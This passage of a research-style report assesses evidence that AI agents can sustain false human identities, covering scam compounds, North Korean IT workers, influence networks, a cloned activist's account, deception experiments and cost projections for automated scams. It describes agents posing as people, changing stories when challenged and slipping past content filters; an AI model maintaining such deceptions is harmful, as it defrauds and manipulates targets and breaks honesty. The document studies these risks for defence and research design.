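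The claim that an agent can stay consistent for weeks without human intervention is graded "not demonstrated". In all three deployments, people corrected false beliefs, rewrote instructions or restored control. AI Village's staff try hard not to intervene, but according to its blog they sometimes do when agents misunderstand their surroundings or stray far from a goal. Late-2025 agents needed less help, and some may have gone a week or more without a serious contradiction, but nobody has checked whether their statements over that time were consistent.

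The failures also don't prove that agents can't stay consistent, because Anthropic's employees and the researchers on Discord were trying to cause trouble, and none of the scaffolds was built solely to protect one identity. The village's chat logs and agents' memories are public, and AI Digest offers grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for analysing its data. Researchers could use this data to get the missing measurement by counting how often each agent contradicts its earlier statements.

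## False identities run by people with AI help

In the shop and in AI Village, an agent did the job and staff stepped in when something went wrong. In criminal and political operations, people usually run the false identity and hand parts of the work to a model. Some of these identities have lasted for months or years, much longer than any in the experiments. Their value as evidence about AI depends on what the model did and when it started.

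### Inside the scam compounds

Even before they had chatbots, romance-baiting gangs kept up personas for months. Gressel and colleagues, who ran the seven-day experiment, also interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. The interviews were mainly about scam compounds in Southeast Asia, where gangs house workers and force many of them to defraud strangers. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

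The researchers mapped the staff of one division in Myanmar, which had about 300 people. Of these, 87% worked on making contact with targets and building trust. The other 13% were senior staff who took the victims' money, laundered it, planned strategy and ran the technology. According to the paper's abstract, 87% of scam labour consists of conversational tasks "readily susceptible to automation". That goes beyond the data, because the figure is a share of the staff in a single division, and those workers also registered accounts, screened targets and sometimes had to get through a video call.

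From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 insiders they interviewed in that period reported daily use of ChatGPT. The sample was not random, since the researchers found people through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, and people from the same compound would describe the same routine. If it had been random, 34 out of 34 would mean that the true share was probably above 90%. Even without a random sample, 34 identical answers would be surprising if the practice were rare.

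| Stage | What AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Making contact | Translated messages and, in some operations, varied the opening line | Ran the accounts, questioned targets and decided whom to pursue |
| Building trust | Polished and translated messages, drafted replies from the chat history and swapped faces in short video calls | Followed the playbook, passed text to and from ChatGPT and dropped unpromising targets |
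| Taking the money | Insiders considered this stage too important to automate | Senior staff took over the victim |

Gressel and colleagues call a use of AI routine if at least 75% of the 34 insiders (26 or more) reported it. Polishing, translation, drafting and face-swapping all met that threshold. Fewer than 35% (11 at most) reported each of three other uses: varied opening messages, shared prompt collections, and trials in which one worker used AI to chat with several victims at once.

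ChatGPT most clearly helped workers write to victims in languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Italian, at what the researchers describe as a native level. It probably also helped them stay consistent, because a worker could paste in the whole conversation before asking for a reply. But the gangs already had scripts, weeks of training and managers to keep a persona consistent when several workers shared it, much as a scaffold does for a model.

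Workers also dropped targets who answered rarely or kept expressing doubts, so the personas that lasted for months lasted with people who had already shown they were inclined to believe them.

None of the insiders described a gang that had fully automated trust-building. Gressel and colleagues mention reports of automated first contact and saw automation increasing in the early part of trust-building. According to all 145 interviews, senior staff still handled the final extraction of money, because a mistake then could waste weeks of work.

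Insiders said cost was the main barrier, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to a model. This is hard to reconcile with the cost of Chatterbox, the system that posed as scam victims in 2025, which spent about $2 a day in total on its models. It held 765 conversations averaging 7.8 days over about 50 days, so roughly 120 were open at any time (765 × 7.8 ÷ 50) and each cost less than two cents a day.

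The choice of model may be part of the explanation. Chatterbox ran on cheap Chinese models, which the gangs told their workers to avoid for fear of surveillance by the Chinese government. The $2 also excludes the cost of the software and of the people who checked the replies. Or the insiders may have been describing the prices of late 2024. If only cost was holding the gangs back, their reason for using forced labour may already be weaker than when the insiders spoke.

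The interviews would also tend to miss fully automated operations, because a gang that had replaced its workers with agents would have no trafficking survivors for a charity to refer to researchers. Nobody interviewed reported full automation, which is good evidence about compounds that still depend on labour but much weaker evidence about operations that never had a compound.

### Remote workers from North Korea

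A worker hired under a false name has to keep up the persona for as long as the job lasts. North Korea has long placed IT workers in foreign companies this way to get around sanctions, and the FBI estimates the scheme brings in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. In its August threat report, Anthropic (2025) described how operators of the scheme used Claude through many accounts.

The operators used Claude to invent work histories, fit their CVs to particular jobs and rehearse for interviews. Some also used it during coding tests. Once hired, the operators used it to write and correct code, respond to reviews and write messages to colleagues. They decided which jobs to seek, asked for each piece of help and passed the results on to the employer.

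In Anthropic's breakdown of this activity, coding of various kinds made up 90% and interview preparation 10%. Inventing a biography and writing to colleagues have no separate share, although the report gives examples of both. The model seems to have sustained these personas mainly by doing the job. An employer who receives working code on time has little reason to ask who wrote it, whereas the target of a romance scam gets nothing from the relationship except the persona.

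Anthropic concludes that the operators depended completely on AI and could not write code or communicate professionally without it. The simulated examples in its report suggest serious gaps in their knowledge, since one operator asks what a smiley means and another needs help with a colleague's remark about a picnic. But Anthropic sees only the tasks that people bring to Claude, so it could not tell from its records whether a worker had solved nine problems alone before asking about the tenth or could solve none.

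The case study does not give the number of personas or how long any job lasted. Anthropic estimates that about 80% of the usage was consistent with having a job, but its statement that the workers held positions at Fortune 500 companies relies on public reporting. Its suggestion that each operator can now hold several jobs at once is an inference. The scheme is older than the models, and Anthropic points out that North Korea used to train workers for years at elite universities. AI may have allowed North Korea to use people with less training, which is different from making a false identity last longer.

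### A hundred personas for hire

A persona in a political influence network is much easier to maintain, because it can mostly like and share other people's posts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an "influence-as-a-service" operation that ran more than 100 accounts on Facebook and X for paying clients in several countries. According to The Hacker News (2025), the accounts promoted or undermined European, Iranian, Emirati and Kenyan interests while posing as political moderates.

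The operator built the network and gave every account a persona with a political alignment. Claude helped create these personas and keep them consistent, wrote replies in the appropriate language and drafted prompts for image generators. It also decided, within limits set by the clients' political aims, whether an account should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. Anthropic considered this use new because earlier operations had used models mainly to write.

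Anthropic reports that the accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts and that none of their content went viral. That averages between 100 and 1,000 real accounts for each of the about 100 personas. In its summary, Anthropic doesn't separate likes from conversations or report how many people replied, so the figure doesn't show how many people the personas convinced.

The summary also doesn't give a duration. It describes a strategy of sustained, long-term engagement, and The Hacker News likewise writes that the operation prioritized persistence, but neither description shows that any account lasted for months. Even running an account that did last would have required remembering very little about any one person.

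### Eight months of AI in a five-year persona

The longest-running identity in these cases is the "American Patriot", a supposed American conservative on the messaging service Telegram. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona*, published in May 2026, traces the channel to one Russian-speaking man and names the operation "Patriot Bait". The headline describes a five-year campaign, but the security company's own timeline shows that AI arrived late:

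| Period | What the channel posted | Reported use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 to 2022 | Mostly posts forwarded from two channels promoting cryptocurrency fraud | None |
| January 2023 to September 2025 | Links to mainstream news with a few conspiracy keywords | None |
| September 2025 to May 2026 | AI-generated images, then posts written entirely by AI | Google's Gemini |

The man ran the persona without AI for about 55 months and with it for about eight, so he used AI for roughly an eighth of that time. The share for AI-written text is smaller, because the AI images came first and Trend Micro says the channel adopted AI-generated content in early 2026.

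The automated system used Gemini to rewrite news stories in the voice of an American veteran, in a style familiar to followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory. It then sent each post privately to the operator, who approved it before publication. He could turn off this check and let the system publish by itself.

After a 16-hour session in which the operator and Gemini set up servers and designed the posting system, he apparently slept for about nine hours. While he was away, the channel posted every 20 minutes all night, which would be about 27 posts, and Russian slang slipped into the English. Both errors could have undermined the persona of an American who sleeps at night. The operator had to notice the schedule problem himself, and Gemini fixed it quickly once he complained.

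The operator had already run the channel alone for more than four years, so Patriot Bait is a poor example of AI replacing a team of writers. With AI, he took on more work and more kinds of work. Gemini helped him write original posts, manage servers and guess passwords, and a chatbot running on another company's model, Venice.ai, was meant to keep followers engaged. Trend Micro concludes that AI drastically cut the resources such an operation needs. That is plausible, but the company doesn't compare his hours or results before and after September 2025.

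The results were modest. The channel had about 17,000 subscribers, though Trend Micro doesn't report how many joined after the switch to AI. The operator broke into 29 website administrator accounts and at least one company, and emptied at least one victim's cryptocurrency wallet. His digital token failed before it made any meaningful money, and the chatbot wasn't working when the investigators examined it. He posted a fake wallet program to the channel on 9 September 2025, so any trust he exploited with it must have been built almost entirely in the years before he used AI.

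This case is, however, unusually good evidence of who did what, because the operator had accidentally exposed his working files. Trend Micro could read his instructions and complaints to the model as well as the finished posts. The company sells security products and advertises them in its report, but it had no model of its own to defend. The report documents a broadcast channel, in which the persona spoke to thousands of people at once and seldom had to remember what it had told any of them.

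### A cloned activist and a recruiter without Arabic

A false identity is harder to maintain in private conversation, which features in two cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). The report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

Anthropic links the first operation to the MEK, an Iranian opposition group in exile. The operators cloned an activist's Telegram account and had an agent running on Claude read about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style. They then used the agent to hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise AI was involved. The operators also analysed about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran, and collected data on others by city, occupation and arrest history.

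This operation combined a false identity, research on the targets, messages in a familiar voice and a political goal. The agent kept long-term memory files, which let it keep producing content without a person directing each session. This operation comes closest to the broad claim about agents of all the real operations described here.

People still controlled much of the operation. They chose the activist, wrote standing instructions into the memory files and had a committee approve material. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the committee saw individual chat messages, and it calls the account "AI-assisted", so it's unclear whether the agent or a person sent them. It also doesn't report how long any conversation lasted, whether a contact became suspicious or whether anybody agreed to help the group. The agent also had an advantage that an invented persona lacks, because the contacts already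 knew and presumably trusted the man it was imitating.

In the second case, an operator aligned with the Chinese government tried to recruit people in Syria who might have access to Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. The operator, who worked in Chinese and knew no Arabic, offered them payment for information. Claude identified people who might be vulnerable because of debt or separation from their families, and scored candidates by how approachable they seemed. It drafted messages in Syrian Arabic, translated replies as they came in and advised on what to write next. It also acted as an expert reviewer, checking the deception for mistakes in dialect and military vocabulary.

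The operator ran this effort for several days and would have needed an interpreter to do it without Claude. This is strong evidence that a model can supply a skill the whole persona depends on. But a person managed every conversation, and Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone accepted the offer. Claude refused some requests, including one to create fake personas on a large scale.

### Larger networks, little response

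The other identities in Anthropic's 2026 report belong mostly to networks that resemble the service from 2025 but have more accounts:

| Operation | False accounts | Reach, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| French advertising agency | About 70 accounts for fake news sites and over 250 that commented | Little engagement from real people |
| Turkish company's platform for Malaysian elections | About 1,000 | No evidence of spread to real communities |
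| Campaign linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 | Several platforms, with no confirmed effect on policy |

Only the French network has dates that allow an estimate of how long it ran. Most of its commenting accounts were created in June and July 2025, and Anthropic disrupted the operation no earlier than December. The network was at least four months old by then, though individual accounts may have stopped posting long before. Its sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists. A false byline can easily last for months if no reader writes to the journalist.

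Anthropic found that most content from such operations drew little or no real engagement. The widest reach came from state broadcasters, which already had an audience. This fits the Patriot Bait case, where a person had gathered followers over years before using the model to write.

OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) provides similar evidence. It describes a group of accounts, probably from China, whose operators posed as Americans from various backgrounds and used ChatGPT to write posts against data centres. They wrote their prompts in Chinese and asked for posts in English and Chinese. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) contains the same case, so the two publications count as one observation. The case documents people using a model to write as someone else, not a model maintaining a false identity by itself.

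Google's 2026 findings are about autonomy more than identity. According to Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals*, Google's threat researchers report that hackers are moving from simple chatbots to systems that make decisions without human oversight. The example closest to a persona is an Iranian group that had Gemini work out the details of realistic fake images for social engineering. A convincing face is only the first step in keeping up an identity, and Gizmodo's account includes no persona that an agent maintained over time. Microsoft's work appears only through Anthropic's reference to a July 2026 Microsoft report on a method of stealing data from hotel guests, which has no bearing on how long a persona can last.

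An account's age can also overstate how long a false identity has existed. Graphika, a company that investigates online networks, studied video channels with AI-generated presenters. Some of the channels dated back to 2007, but several had deleted their old videos and returned with a new subject or presenter.

### What threat reports can't show

An AI developer usually sees little beyond what people ask its model to do. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't follow an influence operation directly once the operation goes live, and that it then depends on public sources and other companies. The man behind Patriot Bait used models from two companies, so neither company could have seen the whole operation in its own records. An employer or social network sees the persona but not who or what wrote its words.

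Linvill and Warren (2024), in *Digital Yard Signs*, identified at least 686 accounts on X that used language models to reply to real users about American elections while posing as conservatives. Because the researchers work outside the AI companies, their study confirms that such networks exist without relying on a developer's word. Outside researchers have a much harder time establishing how often a person corrected the model.

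The known cases are a biased sample. Anthropic writes that its cases are not typical and that it chose "the most notable and novel threat activity", which favours unusual and sophisticated uses of AI. Early detection, by contrast, makes operations look less effective, because those that Anthropic stops while people are still building them have no chance to find an audience. Careless operators, such as the man who left his files exposed, are also easier to catch.

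Detection also biases the evidence on how long operations last. If investigators had a 10% chance of discovering an operation in each month it ran, they would find 10% of those that ended after one month but 72% of those that would otherwise run for a year (1 − 0.9¹²). Long operations would be heavily over-represented in the reports, even if most attempts collapsed within weeks. Discovery also cuts some operations short, so their reported duration may be less than they would have reached.

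Friendly conversation is especially hard to detect. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 romance-baiting dialogues, each covering seven days of contact and trust-building, and ran them through three widely used content filters. The filters flagged between 1.6% and 18.8% of the dialogues, and every flag was a mistake, such as treating an affectionate joke as harassment. One of the filters, Meta's Llama Guard 3, caught 97.6% of simulated tax scams, in which the scammer makes threats. Developers' investigators have better tools than these filters, which judge single messages, but the result suggests that threat reports may still miss the slow, friendly part of a deception more often than the part that involves malware.

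Even a perfect record of AI use would not show how much difference the AI made. If every worker in a compound uses ChatGPT, there is no comparison group. Victims lost large sums to romance-baiting before 2024, and North Korean workers held foreign jobs before they could ask a model for code. Measuring the difference would require comparing similar personas with and without AI, or tracking one operation's replies and income through the month when it adopted a model. None of these reports does either. Anthropic tries to estimate how much AI adds to an attacker's speed, scale and depth, but those estimates are judgements about individual cases.

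People can do serious harm with AI that has little autonomy. Anthropic notes in its 2026 report that people directed every step of several of the most serious hacking cases. A scammer can also ruin a victim while copying each reply out of ChatGPT by hand.

### Grades for helping and for acting alone

The claim that AI helps people sustain personas for months gets a high grade, provided that "helps" means doing part of the regular work. Insiders described this help to Gressel and colleagues, Trend Micro found it in an operator's own files covering about eight months, and Anthropic saw it in the records of its model. These independent teams had different kinds of access but describe much the same division of labour. The help can be essential, as in the Syria case, where the persona could not have existed without a translator.

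The grade doesn't extend to the stronger claim that AI makes personas last longer or deceive more people. The evidence for that claim is low-grade. It consists of the operators' evident belief that the tools are worth using and the judgement of companies that have no comparison group. The operators may well be right, because people seldom keep using a tool every day if it doesn't help them.

The claim that AI sustains personas alone in real operations is not demonstrated. No insider reported it, and the operator of Patriot Bait had to repair his persona after one night. The University of Zurich's Reddit accounts don't demonstrate it either, because a researcher reviewed their comments. The cloned activist is the case most likely to change the grade. The grade would rise to at least low if the agent's chat records showed that it talked with contacts for weeks without anyone checking or correcting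 it, and that the contacts kept believing it. It would rise to moderate if outsiders could also examine those records.

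## From days to weeks: how far the results can be extended

Nobody has published a record of an agent keeping up a false identity for weeks without people checking its messages. People who claim that agents can do this, or soon will, are extrapolating from shorter or more closely supervised cases. Some of them are forecasters who write about spying, hacking and extremism. The seven-day test also allows a rough projection, but one week of contact leaves a very wide range of possible outcomes over six weeks.

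### What forecasters claim

*The Digital Case Officer* (September 2025), by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, looks one to three years ahead, to agents that help recruit spies. It draws on public sources and on workshops with intelligence and AI experts. Mulligan (2026), a former CIA officer, argues in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that spying through human sources will matter more as AI spreads. His article appeared in the agency's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, but the views are his own. Yeo (2026), in *When AI Agents Recruit*, considers agents that would draw people into extremism. Another forecast, from March 2026, is about agents that would attack well-defended computer networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight.

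The table separates what these forecasters report as fact from what they predict and advise.

| Subject | Observation | Projection | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting spies | Iranian operators have used language models to write phishing emails | One AI system holds hundreds of long-term conversations at once | A human officer approves every recruitment |
| Hacking | The length of software tasks that models can complete has doubled about every seven months | Agents run whole operations by about 2028 to 2030 | Governments track progress and protect critical services |
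| The future of human spying | In limited settings, models rival people at persuasion | Fake content floods digital channels | Officers keep using face-to-face methods |
| Extremist recruitment | There is no evidence of organised use of chatbots to radicalise people | Agents find, contact and cultivate recruits | The law bans agents from making first contact with people |

The long conversations in the first row are the projection closest to sustained deception, but SCSP presents no test of them. It says they are possible "in theory", if technology were the only limit. It later claims that agents can already reproduce the main tasks of recruitment "with remarkable fidelity", but the two works it cites for this date from 2013 and 2015, before modern language models existed. SCSP also writes that an AI "never forgets a detail", but in memory tests by Zhu and colleagues, some agents lost most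 of their stored facts and others attached facts to the wrong person.

SCSP opens with a fictional scene set in 2028, written by a language model. Even in this story, the agent exchanges messages with its target for only about a week before a human officer takes over and later meets him in person. SCSP's practical advice is also cautious. It recommends pilot projects, regular attempts by outsiders to break the system, and a log of every message. It expects that building deep trust will always require a person.

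The hacking forecast starts with a model from December 2025 that succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 6 hours and 34 minutes. If that length doubles every seven months, it reaches a working month of 192 hours after 4.9 doublings, in late 2028. The same calculation for hacking tasks, starting from 1 hour and 20 minutes and doubling every eight months, gives spring 2030.

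This trend predicts about 11 hours for May 2026, but METR's estimate for that month was at least 16, so software progress may already be ahead of it. But a spy or a fraudster often gets only one chance. If the agent has to succeed 80% of the time instead of half, the starting length falls by 2.8 doublings to 55 minutes, which would delay the result by about 20 months. The forecasters call their extrapolation naive and note that the tasks leave out skills such as avoiding exposure over a long period, which is probably closer to maintaining a persona than writing software is.

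Mulligan describes his article as "normative, not positive", meaning that it covers what intelligence officers should do, not what is happening now. Most of his proposals have a model advise an officer, for example on how to approach a source before a meeting. He also predicts that dishonest informants will use AI to invent secrets and maintain a persona through an agency's vetting. They would have to keep up the persona in front of wary professionals, but a person would still be running it, and Mulligan gives no actual case.

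According to Yeo, before agents could recruit extremists, they would need to create and run false accounts by themselves so that they could make credible first contact. AISI's Mythos 5 agent did part of this when it opened accounts under invented names, but its contact was not very credible. In the radicalisation cases Yeo describes, chatbots reinforced beliefs that people already held, and no recruiter was using the chatbots to reach them.

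### Projecting six weeks from one

The seven-day test by Gressel and colleagues covered 22 people for seven days each, or 154 days of contact. A persona collapses, for this purpose, when the participant concludes that the partner is an AI. Suppose that the chance of this, p, is the same every day. If no persona collapsed, the 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which 154 days without a collapse would happen only 5% of the time:

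(1 − p)¹⁵⁴ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1.9%.

At that rate, 44% of personas would survive for 42 days (0.9807⁴² ≈ 0.44).

According to Greenberg, however, one participant worked out without help that the partner was an AI. Counting this as one collapse raises the upper limit on the daily collapse rate to about 3.0%, and the chance of the false identity surviving 42 days could be as low as 27%.

These figures are the pessimistic end of what the data allow. One collapse in 154 days is a rate of 0.65% a day, and at that rate 76% of personas would last 42 days. The single collapse is also consistent with a rate low enough for 99% to last that long. These estimates are all extrapolations, because the study has no observations after the seventh day.

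The calculation also depends on three assumptions, and the first is that the risk stays constant. It might fall, because the most suspicious people see through the persona early and those who remain are more trusting. It might also rise as the persona's claims accumulate. An agent that states ten facts about itself each day has stated 70 after a week, which form 2,415 pairs that could contradict each other. After six weeks it has stated 420, which form about 88,000 pairs, 36 times as many. Few people remember enough to notice most contradictions, but the number of possible contradictions grows much faster than the number of days.

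The next table starts from the same result, one collapse among 22 people in the first week, and changes only how the risk develops:

| Daily risk | Personas surviving for 42 days |
|---|---|
| Falls to zero after the first week | 95% |
| Stays constant | 76% |
| Rises in proportion to the number of days | 22% |

A single collapse is not enough to determine which row is closest to the truth. Testing more people for one week would make the estimate for that week more precise, but it would do much less to establish what happens in the fifth week.

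The second assumption is that the 154 days are independent. All the conversations used the same scaffold and one of two personas, a man for the 14 women and a woman for the 8 men, so a flaw in one backstory could affect many conversations. Days with the same person are also connected, because someone who has decided that a partner is human will probably interpret later mistakes generously. The real uncertainty is therefore likely to be greater than the 95% limits indicate.

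The calculation also assumes that the target keeps talking. Even with a required daily minimum, 10 of the 32 people who started the main study left. If a real operation kept 22 of every 32 targets each week, only about 11% would remain after six weeks (0.6875⁶). This is a very rough guide, because real targets don't have to reply and aren't paid for finishing, but they also don't have to spend half an hour a day texting two strangers. It suggests that long deceptions may end more often because the target loses interest than because the target stops believing them.

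### Long chains and large numbers

Besides keeping its persona believable, an agent carrying out a deception has to find the right person, get a reply, build trust and obtain what it wants. If each of these five stages succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence succeeds 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

The stages are probably not independent, because some people are easier to deceive than others. Suppose the agent gets past each stage 95% of the time with the trusting half of its targets and 65% of the time with the wary half. The average for each stage is still 80%, but the agent completes the whole sequence with 44% of targets, and 87% of those are from the trusting half. Scam compounds rely on the same effect when they question people early and drop those who keep expressing doubts.

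The stages are also unlikely to be equally hard. In Hoxhunt's tests, 2.8% of employees clicked on an AI-written message. If a similar share of strangers answered the first message, and the other four stages still succeeded 80% of the time each, the overall success rate would be about 1.1%. Making the persona more consistent would help very little, because most attempts would fail when the target didn't answer the first message.

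A low success rate may still be enough for a criminal. At an overall success rate of 0.5%, an operation that approaches 10,000 people would succeed with 50. Chatterbox's models cost less than two cents per conversation per day. If all 10,000 conversations lasted six weeks, the models would cost about $8,400, or $168 for each success. Gressel and colleagues report that victims of romance-baiting frequently lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. The agents wouldn't need to handle the theft, since people could take over those 50 cases.

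False profiles could cost more than the models. According to Gressel and colleagues, scammers often pay $70 to $100 to set one up. If each profile reaches 100 people before the platform removes it, 10,000 targets require 100 profiles, which cost up to $10,000. If each reaches only one person, the profiles cost up to $1 million, or $20,000 per success. Platforms could therefore make such an operation unprofitable by removing profiles quickly, even if they never recognised a conversation as AI-written.

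The argument from scale applies when any victim will do. A spy who needs one particular official gains nothing from 9,999 other conversations and, at a 0.5% success rate, will almost certainly fail. An attacker who could use any of a company's 200 employees is somewhere in between. At least one attempt would succeed 63% of the time (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰) if the attempts were independent, but the first employee to report a suspicious contact could warn the other 199.

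Agents could soon cause serious harm even if they are unreliable, so evidence of harm wouldn't show that they can reliably deceive a chosen person for weeks. That would require a much higher success rate with each target.

### Reasons to expect better or worse results

Models newer than those in the seven-day test forget less, at least with some scaffolds, and this could matter more over six weeks than over one. Participants excused a forgetful partner for a week but might be less patient over a month.

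Gressel and colleagues consider full automation of these scams inevitable, because models are getting cheaper and police raids are making compounds full of forced workers harder to run. This is a projection, and it covers only the stages before the scammers take the money.

More capable models might also get better at noticing when a target grows suspicious and changing their approach. There is little evidence for this. The Mythos 5 agent quickly changed its story when Demir challenged it, but he did not withdraw his accusation.

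The main reasons for pessimism about agents have less to do with how well they write. Twenty of the 22 participants identified the AI once they knew there was one. Mulligan rejects the objection that people will always be able to recognise AI-written language and will come to distrust it. He thinks they won't always be able to recognise it. Most participants did recognise the 2025 agent, at least when they had a week of messages to look back on and only two partners to choose between, but this may not be true of future agents.

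Mulligan also argues that people should become more wary. A message can convince someone because it is true or because the writer is persuasive, and the reader can't tell how much each contributed. Suppose that 80% of genuine strangers seem convincing but only 20% of impostors do. Genuine strangers are then four times as likely to seem convincing, so seeming convincing is good evidence that a stranger is genuine. If AI helps 80% of impostors seem convincing too, it is no longer evidence. A sensible person would then rely on other checks, such as a meeting or a call to someone they already know.

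This is an argument about what people ought to do, but in the seven-day test hardly anyone checked. Habits may change as people hear about more cases of AI fraud, but lonely or isolated people, whom scammers prefer to target, may have the fewest people to ask.

Calls and meetings would be a harder test than any text chat. Neither the seven-day test nor Chatterbox included them, and in the scam compounds people conduct the video calls, even when software swaps their faces. A software agent cannot attend a meeting in person, so it would need a human accomplice or a new excuse each time. Never having spoken also becomes stranger as a friendship goes on.

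Platforms are probably most likely to catch an agent early on. Reddit removed most of the University of Zurich's AI accounts, and most scam targets first meet the scammer on a public service or through an unexpected message. Scammers then move promising targets to encrypted apps, where the original platform can no longer see the conversation. Gressel and colleagues propose looking for patterns across a whole conversation, such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of investment, but this requires access to the messages. They also suggest that users give the other party small tasks that people do better than models, such as certain counting problems, though this defence will weaken as models improve.

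If the target is willing, stays in text chat and tells nobody about the friendship, newer agents would probably do better than the 2025 agent, and some would probably last for several weeks. There is much less reason to expect this if the target insists on a video call, asks a colleague about the stranger, or has received a specific warning, because better memory and cheaper models do little to overcome those obstacles.

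### A test that would reduce the uncertainty

A well-designed experiment could replace much of this guesswork. It should last 42 days, because researchers need data from the later weeks to tell whether the risk of collapse rises or falls. Contact over that long would have to be less intense, to keep participants from becoming too attached. The partners could be people who share a hobby or profession and exchange a few messages a day, without romance or discussion of money. Researchers could first run it for 14 days and continue only if an independent safety board agreed.

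Participants would consent in advance to receiving messages from strangers within the following six months. The researchers would tell them that some of these strangers might misrepresent themselves, and that the researchers might look up public information about participants. They would not tell participants when the contact would begin or what the study was comparing. Giving consent would make people somewhat more suspicious than usual, but a long wait would reduce this effect. Payment would not depend on replying, so anyone who lost interest could stop replying.

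The protections that Gressel and colleagues used are a good starting point for a six-week study. They screened volunteers for severe distress, reviewed the chats daily and ran automatic alerts for worrying words. They planned to pause both chats and telephone any participant who showed moderate distress, and to stop at once and refer anyone in severe distress to counselling. At the end they revealed the deception and let participants delete their data. A six-week study should add a weekly call from a welfare worker who takes no part in the conversations. It should also keep the agent's code and instructions private, as Gressel and colleagues did.

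The researchers would randomly assign each participant to one of three partners: an agent working alone, an agent whose messages people may correct, or a human with long experience building relationships by text, such as a professional fundraiser. All three would use the same personas and make the same final request, which avoids the problem of the two different apps. Half of each group would receive a specific warning that AI systems sometimes pose as people, to measure how much the deception depends on an unsuspecting target.

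Staff would log every restart, edit, blocked message and recovered account, along with what the agent would otherwise have sent. They could stop a conversation with the unassisted agent for safety, but not repair it. The difference between the two agent groups would then show how much of an agent's apparent persistence comes from human help, which the Chatterbox study left unclear.

The main outcome would be the share of participants who are still replying by choice and still believe the persona on day 42. Anyone who had left by then would count as a failure. Asking people whether they believe the persona may make them suspicious, so the researchers would question different people at different times and end each person's participation afterwards. They might question 50 randomly chosen people in each group on day 7, another 50 on day 21 and the remaining 100 on day 42. With 100 people per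 group on the last day, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 40%.

The final request should be for something that goes against participants' interests but doesn't really harm them. The researchers could give each participant a code worth a small bonus and tell them never to share it. On the last day the partner would ask for the code, and the researchers would pay the bonus whether or not the participant shared it. Giving away the code would be better evidence of successful deception than installing a harmless app. Readers who don't know which partners were agents would also count the contradictions in each week's messages, to show whether they accumulate as projected.

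Researchers could reduce some of the uncertainty without deceiving anyone else. Spokoyny and colleagues could publish how each Chatterbox conversation ended and how often reviewers changed a reply. Gressel and colleagues could report the day each participant first expressed doubt. That would show whether the doubts came mostly at the start or the end of the week, though 22 people are too few to establish how the risk changes over time.
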